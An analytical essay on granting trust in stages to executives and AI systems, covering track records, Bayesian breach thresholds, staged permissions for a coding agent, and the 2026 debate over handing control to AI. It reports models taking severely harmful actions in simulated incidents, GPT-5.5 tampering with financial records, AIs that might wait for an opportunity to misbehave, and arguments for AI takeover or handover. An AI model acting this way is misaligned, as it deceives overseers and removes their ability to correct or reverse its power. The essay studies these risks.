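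They also argue that an AI that becomes powerful enough to take over will have options it never had in training, and perhaps new ways of thinking. Habits that were adequate for a weaker system could then fail, even if the AI had never hidden anything.

Critics answer that the last step to real power may be small. If capability grows gradually, developers can see how each generation handles slightly more power and correct what goes wrong before the next. In 2022, Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, agreed with Yudkowsky that developers have to succeed on the first critical attempt, but argued that they can learn a lot from experiments and failures before it.

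Carlsmith similarly holds that every move to a new set of dangerous inputs is a new attempt without room for mistakes, but that success at one is meaningful evidence about the methods behind it. A powerful AI that behaves safely after the first move could also help its developers with later ones.

Small steps reduce the risk only if each success makes the next step safer. Suppose capability grows in ten steps, and the first carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. If the risks are independent and stay at 5 percent because nobody learns anything, the chance of getting through all ten is about 60 percent. If each success halves the risk of the next step, the chance is about 90 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to learn little from the early steps about the one that matters, while their critics expect people to learn a lot.

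The record of recent Claude models has evidence for both sides. In the simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, four earlier models did something severely harmful in 21 to 39 percent of runs. Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent, so a prediction based on the earlier models would have been far too low. Pre-release testing didn't give warning either. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training on accepting limits. The company chose the version without it because that version was more pleasant to use and looked only slightly worse in tests, within the normal variation between runs. Anthropic now considers leaving out that training a mistake.

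However, developers learned from the failure. The extra training reduced biased reasoning in a later experiment, and three newer models had harmful-action rates of 12 to 33 percent in the simulation. But people survived these failures and could investigate them. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with a failure that would leave nobody able to train a successor.

A favourable judgement about one generation of models may also go out of date quickly. In October 2025 Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that models Anthropic had deployed by that summer would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. They called it "very low, but not fully negligible". That judgement didn't cover the newer models involved in the later incidents. Those incidents also caused no catastrophe, so they don't refute it.

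Critics also point out that developers can examine what happens inside a model. This could distinguish two systems that behave identically in every test, which the theorem rules out using behaviour alone. The evidence from this method is limited so far. In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals gave only weak evidence that its statements were more confident than its internal state. Researchers would also have to check that a sign of deception found in safe tests still indicates deception when the model has real power.

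### What people share and what AI systems allow

Carlsmith is confident in Bob for reasons beyond Bob's record. People know roughly what human friendship is like, partly from their own experience, and history contains many cases of people who had the chance to kill a friend. The finance director's board can use what it knows about ambition and shame, and it can look up what happened to other executives. An AI system's polite answers may come from something unlike human goodwill, and no past AI system has had the power to take over.

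AI developers can also run experiments that are impossible with people. They can start thousands of copies of a system from the same point, change one fact and compare what the copies do. The board can't send the finance director back to the quarter when her bonus was at risk, double the bonus and see whether she still reports honestly. Carlsmith expects AI systems to undergo far more behavioural testing than people do, even people in the most sensitive posts. He warns that understanding an AI system as well as we understand people might not be enough if the system could take over the world, since we might not trust a person with that power either.

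Rerunning a scenario can show how often a model does something, which a single run can't. In one scenario from Lynch and colleagues, a company founder wanted to hide a suspicious payment from investors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tampered with the records in 13 of 20 runs. Someone who had seen only one of the other seven runs could easily have concluded that the model would never do so.

Copies of a model share the same dispositions, so good behavior by thousands of them is not thousands of independent pieces of evidence. If the model has learned to wait for an unmistakable opportunity to misbehave, every copy will wait. This similarity also makes a failure in deployment more dangerous. A flaw in a widely used model is present wherever the model is used, whereas one dishonest finance director does not make finance directors at other companies dishonest.

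## Deciding how much to entrust, and in what steps

Whether to give an actor a role depends on how much harm a breach could do, as well as how likely one is. A 2 percent chance of a breach may be tolerable in someone who controls a travel budget and far too high in someone who controls a pension fund.

### The highest acceptable chance of a breach

Suppose a role brings a benefit B if the actor keeps the trust and a loss L if the actor breaks it, both compared with refusing the actor the role. If p is the chance of a breach, the expected gain from going ahead is

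(1 − p) × B − p × L

This is above zero only if

p < B / (B + L)

If the loss would be as large as the benefit, any chance of loss below 50 percent is acceptable. If the loss would be 50 times the benefit, the limit is 1/51, or about 2 percent, and at 1,000 times it is about 0.1 percent. A board that couldn't survive the loss should set a lower limit, because the rule is based only on averages.

Now suppose that 10 percent of candidates for chief executive are opportunists, who would each commit a breach in the new role with probability 0.5, and that the other 90 percent never would. Let c be the chance that an opportunist would have a record as clean as the finance director's. By Bayes' rule, her chance of committing a breach is

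0.5 × (0.1 × c) / (0.1 × c + 0.9)

| Her record | c | Chance she is an opportunist | Chance of a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown | – | 10% | 5.0% |
| Clean under close supervision | 0.8 | 8.2% | 4.1% |
| Clean through unsupervised temptations | 0.2 | 2.2% | 1.1% |

Suppose a breach would do 50 times as much harm as she would do good in the role. The board should then appoint her if she built her clean record unsupervised, but turn her down if she built an equally clean one under supervision.

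The decision changes when c is about 0.37, so the board can ask whether more than 37 in 100 opportunists would have done what she did. That may well be true of her 11 tempting quarters, because auditors and a superior were watching her. If she reported a double bonus payment that nobody else had noticed, far fewer opportunists would have done the same.

A board also has to appoint somebody. If a rival has the unsupervised record and she has only the supervised one, she would have to offer roughly 2.6 times the rival's benefit to be the better choice, assuming a breach by either would do the same damage.

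### Which assumption matters most

The table shows how far each assumption could rise, with the others unchanged, before the board should refuse.

| Assumption | Value used | Limit with the supervised record | Limit with the unsupervised record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of candidates who are opportunists | 10% | 4.9% | 17% |
| Chance that an opportunist commits a breach in the new role | 50% | 24% | 90% |
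| Loss as a multiple of the benefit | 50 | 23.5 | 91 |
| Chance that anyone else commits a breach | 0% | Over the limit already | 0.9% |

The forecast is roughly the share of opportunists, times c (the ratio of loss to benefit), times the chance that an opportunist commits a breach. Doubling any of these about doubles the result, so the board's least certain estimate matters most. The chance of a breach can at most double from 50 percent, but the estimate of c could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Boards probably spend less time estimating c than on interviews.

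The zero in the last row is the weakest assumption. If even 1 percent of ordinary candidates would commit a breach once in office, the finance director fails even with the better record. At 2 percent, the board should refuse even a candidate it knows is not an opportunist. A figure above zero is plausible, because many leaders in the laboratory experiment on power made selfish choices that they had rejected before they gained power. More evidence of the finance director's past honesty would hardly help, because candidates who change in this way really were honest in their old jobs.

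### Making the loss smaller

A board can also reduce L by adding safeguards that limit the damage. Suppose it has only the supervised record and could run a further test that every honest candidate would pass and three in four of the remaining opportunists would fail. Appointing her only if she passes is worth about 0.42 × B on average, before counting the cost of the test. Appointing her now with safeguards is worth more than that if they cut the loss from 50 times the benefit to below about 13 times.

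Such safeguards include a rule that the board must approve large acquisitions, an internal auditor who reports to the board, and a bonus that the company can take back for several years. They also limit the damage if holding the office changes an honest person, or if someone commits a breach that nobody thought to test for.

It is better to gather more evidence than to rely on safeguards when the worst harm would be immediate and permanent, or when the safeguards would remove most of the benefit. For example, there is little point in appointing a chief executive who needs approval for every decision.

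Being able to remove someone doesn't make the decision to trust them fully reversible. Dismissing a chief executive prevents further breaches but doesn't recover the money already lost, and it helps only if the board finds out in time. The board's power to dismiss can also weaken if the chief executive later becomes its chair. Boivie, Gee and colleagues (2025), in *Do boards learn to hire?*, studied 1,345 appointments of chief executives at large American companies. Only 14 percent of the new chief executives also became chair at the start, but 57 percent of those they replaced had held both posts. Part of the gap may be because combining the posts became less popular between generations. Even so, a board that wants to keep its power to dismiss should decide at the outset who will chair it in five years.

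### Raising the stakes in steps

A board can give an actor a little power and add more after good conduct. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, models a partnership in which neither side knows whether the other is trustworthy. The partners jointly set how much is at stake, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. Watson shows that only one equilibrium, in which the partners start small, meets a strict condition on renegotiation, roughly that they wouldn't want to change their plan along the way.

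Starting with small stakes limits the damage from an early betrayal. It also lets an opportunist choose between a small gain now and a larger one later, and the better choice depends partly on how fast the stakes grow. Suppose an opportunist values a gain next year at 90 percent of the same gain today. If the stakes grow by less than about 11 percent a year, the opportunist gains nothing by waiting, leaving aside the value of the post itself. If the stakes double every year, the opportunist does better to wait until the last increase.

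A companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, finds that the two kinds of partner can be told apart much faster in some equilibria than under the renegotiation condition. A board that fixes a schedule in advance may therefore learn at a different speed from one that adjusts it after each good year.

The size of the steps also matters. Suppose full power is 100 and opportunists' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Suppose also that each opportunist commits a breach at the first level of power that reaches their threshold, causing a loss proportional to that level.

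| Levels of power | Opportunists exposed before full power | Average loss from an opportunist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0% | 100 |
| 10, then 100 | 10% | 91 |
| 50, then 100 | 50% | 75 |
| 90, then 100 | 90% | 91 |
| 25, 50, 75, then 100 | 75% | 62.5 |

A trial at a power level of 10 risks little harm but exposes almost no opportunists. A trial at 90 exposes most of them, but only after letting them do nearly as much harm as they could at full power. Raising power in several even steps works better than either trial, though a quarter of the opportunists still reach full power. If the prospect of full power leads all the opportunists to wait until they are past 75, the steps expose none of them early.

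Laboratory experiments give some support to starting small. James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson reported in 2006 that pairs who played a prisoner's dilemma twice did best when most of the money was at stake in the second game. Maoliang Ye and colleagues found in 2020 that groups coordinated better at high stakes if the stakes had risen gradually than if they had started high or risen suddenly. Nobody in that experiment could gain by betraying the others, so it is better evidence that gradual steps build confidence than that they expose opportunists.

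Extending trust in steps can also be wasteful. *Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) reports an experiment in which people repeatedly decided how far to trust partners of unknown trustworthiness. It found strong evidence that people raise trust gradually when partners reciprocate, but pairs sometimes earned less in total than when they could only trust fully or not at all. One possible reason is that low levels of trust produce little, and an untrustworthy partner loses little by returning small favours, whereas an all-or-nothing offer forces an immediate choice.

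The last step differs from the others because the actor has no later prize to wait for. Nobody can observe how an actor behaves with full power except by granting it. Even as acting chief executive, the finance director would still have the permanent post to win. The board can make the last step smaller by leaving her something to lose after it, such as deferred pay or a contract that the board must actively renew. It can also decide that the last increase in power adds too little benefit to be worth granting.

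### Widening the coding agent's access

Users of AI agents already extend trust in steps. In the Anthropic study of Claude Code, the share of sessions without step-by-step approval rose from about 20 percent among new users to more than 40 percent among those with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent. They seem to move from checking every action to watching and stepping in when needed. This protects them only against harm that happens slowly enough to stop. Users whose agent caused serious harm may have quit before their 750th session, so the figures don't show that the added trust was justified.

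AI developers extend trust too. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September. The company had put the share at over 80 percent in June, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026). Neither percentage measures how closely people reviewed the code. 凤凰网 also reports that Anthropic considers it unsafe to let Claude build the next frontier model autonomously without substantial human oversight and understanding.

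For the retailer, the threshold rule sets a different limit for each kind of command. Suppose skipping review saves $30 of an engineer's time per task, and a wrongful deletion costs $2 million if the data are lost permanently but $2,000 if they can be restored quickly. The acceptable chance of a wrongful deletion is then about 0.0015 percent without a backup and 1.5 percent with one. By the rule of three, the retailer would need some 200,000 relevant clean occasions without a backup, or 200 with one. An afternoon spent checking that the backups work could therefore save the retailer decades of building the longer record. The backups also have to be stored where the agent can't reach them, unlike those at PocketOS.

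The retailer might grant access in this order:

| What the agent may do without review | What clean conduct could show | Worst likely harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read logs and suggest commands | Whether its judgement holds up during outages | A misleading suggestion |
| Restart servers and undo recent changes | Whether it stays within its permissions when something blocks it | A short outage |
| Delete data that engineers can restore for 30 days | Whether it deletes things without permission | Hours of repair work |
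| Delete data permanently | Whether it does so when nobody can undo the result | Loss of the business |

The retailer may never need to grant the last permission. Permanent deletion saves some storage costs compared with deletion after 30 days, and very few companies would risk their customer records for that saving.

At each step, the engineers should record every time a forbidden shortcut was available, including when the agent didn't take it. Each entry should include the model version, the permissions, whether anyone would have reviewed the action, and what other agents had written in the shared log. The agent should not be able to edit the record.

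Some changes make part of the record obsolete.

| Change | What still counts | What starts again from zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model version | Known breaches, and a fraction of the clean occasions | Most of the clean count |
| New tools | Conduct with the old tools | Every situation that the new tools make possible |
| Less review | Skill at the task, and conduct on occasions nobody reviewed | Good conduct that a reviewer would have enforced |

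The fraction in the first row should be small if the developer's versions have differed as widely as the two Claude Opus models did in Gray Swan's tests. The retailer should also make sure the supplier can't replace the model without notice.

When a supplier releases a new version, the retailer should be quicker to discount the old version's good record than its bad one. Otherwise the supplier could erase a breach by releasing an update, even though the training methods that caused it might be unchanged. The retailer can keep counting the old breach against the new version until the new version has passed up the same shortcut many times.

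It also helps to write down in advance what would make the retailer withdraw a permission, and to let each permission expire unless an engineer renews it. Otherwise, an organisation that depends on the agent will find reasons to leave the permission in place after a breach.

### Whether boards learn from experience

These rules leave a lot to judgement, which might improve with practice. Boivie and colleagues tested whether it does for boards hiring chief executives. They compared the average number of chief executives a board's directors had previously helped to hire with how the next chief executive performed. They measured performance as the company's return on assets minus the return predicted from its industry, the year and its condition at the time of the appointment.

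Boards with more experience chose slightly worse performers. An increase of one standard deviation in experience went with a score about 0.9 percentage points lower, or roughly $22 million over a chief executive's whole tenure. That is a small sum for companies whose average revenue was $1.7 billion a year. The scores varied by about ten times as much, so shareholders can infer very little about any one appointment from a board's experience.

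The researchers attribute the result to *superstitious learning*, in which people draw confident lessons from outcomes that had other causes. Boards are prone to this. A chief executive serves about 7 years and a director about 11, so most directors see only one or two successions at a company. Each company is also different, and it is hard to tell how much of its later success is due to the person the board chose.

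Experience of similar appointments didn't help either. The penalty was larger for boards whose directors had hired replacements after involuntary departures, whether or not they were filling the same kind of vacancy again. Experienced boards did choose people who later won more media awards, which may mean they had learned to recognise candidates who impress others.

Boivie and colleagues did not assign directors to boards at random. Companies with hidden problems might recruit directors who have been through many successions, and those problems could make their next chief executives do worse. The researchers adjusted for several such differences, and they estimate that about a quarter of the sample would have to be replaced with cases showing no effect to overturn the result. When they counted only the experience of the board's chair, they found no effect. The safest reading is that experience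 of hiring chief executives doesn't make boards better at it. The study also measured profits, not honesty, and feedback on honesty is even poorer.

Boards do seem to learn something about dismissing chief executives. One study found that boards with more experience of dismissals are more willing to dismiss again, and that their dismissals follow poor performance more closely. Boivie and colleagues later confirmed the first finding. If boards get better at removing people but not at choosing them, keeping an appointment reversible is worth more than another round of interviews.

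The retailer's engineers see the results of thousands of decisions, so they can compare the breach rate they expect at each step with the rate they observe. For rare or hidden breaches, they are in much the same position as a board.

### The dispute over handing control to AI

In late 2026, people in the AI industry argued publicly about *handover*, or handoff, which means giving AI systems lasting control over humanity's direction. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems if it can do so safely. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

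Supporters of handing control to AI appeal to track records. In their view, as Mills describes it, refusing becomes irrational, or even unethical, once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than people can. They argue, for example, that people should drive much less once statistics show that driverless cars are safer.

The comparison with Waymo supports handing over tasks more than handing over control. Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles, each crash does limited harm, and their crash rate can be compared with that of human drivers. When the cars failed on freeways, California barred them from freeways. A lasting transfer of control would happen once, with no comparable cases, and nobody might have the power to reverse it.

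*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), an essay by a blogger visiting the research organisation Forethought, describes the kind of record that would justify handing off to AI systems. The systems would first have to make good decisions at lower stakes, such as running a company, and then advise people on high-stakes decisions for a period. Strong evidence that they weren't scheming would also be needed. It could come from consistently friendly behaviour in important situations where they could have misbehaved, or from an examination of their internal workings that revealed their motives. The systems would also need stable preferences, skill at philosophy, and a willingness to revise their values.

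The weak point of this stepwise plan is its last step. An AI system that wanted lasting control would have every reason to run a company well, so doing so would not show that it could be trusted with that control. Only examining the system's internals could get around this problem, and current methods are far from reliable enough. The essay compares handover to representative democracy, in which people also give power to others, but voters can remove their representatives. An AI system's willingness to change its own values is not a substitute for that power, because the AI would still decide whether to change.

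In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) doubts that any track record could be enough. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could determine that, and what part most people's consent would play.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects handing human control to AI for reasons that no track record could overcome. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. 凤凰网 reports him saying that the argument against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. A dictator with an excellent record would still lack the right to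 rule. Amodei accepts growing automation of particular tasks, such as driving or designing cancer drugs, where a record of good results would count. He suggests that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, may need limits.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's earlier writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders reasonably suggest support for handover. Mills cites a company slide from several years ago that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and notes that Amodei has repeatedly said AI should take over some life-critical decisions. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements, and doubts that the slide went through full corporate approval.

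Leaders of rival companies have also spoken against handover. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept it, and Sam Altman said he wants people to have agency over the future. Both object to the transfer itself, so better test results would not answer their objections. Amodei replied that competitors who talk about human control sell products that automate tasks in much the same way as Anthropic's.

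Power might also pass to AI without anyone deciding that it should. In the Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticises an unspoken agreement in the industry that this will happen. He says people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Each small grant of power could be based on a good record and look reversible, but together the grants could leave institutions unable to work without AI. Bentham's Bulldog expects that even a gradual handover would include some distinct decisions, such as giving AI control of the legal system, and people could still demand evidence at those points.

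Mowshowitz argues that the opponents have no workable alternative either. He thinks every other plan is unstable or worse, except not building superintelligent AI at all. Boaz Barak, who thinks people should keep control, proposes using monitoring and trustworthy AI systems to hold dangerous ones in check. Mowshowitz objects that this would require limiting the pace of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to do.

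The threshold rule can't settle the dispute, because nobody has a base rate for the risk of handover or of continued human control. But it does show how much the decision depends on the risk of waiting. Suppose handing over control now carries a 10 percent chance of disaster, and ten more years of research would halve it. If people have a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in those ten years, waiting lowers the total risk to about 7 percent. If they have an 8 percent chance, waiting raises it to nearly 13 percent. Supporters of an early handover need to show that the human risk is closer to the higher figure. A clean record for AI systems would not show this, because the human risk depends on how well people would manage without them.
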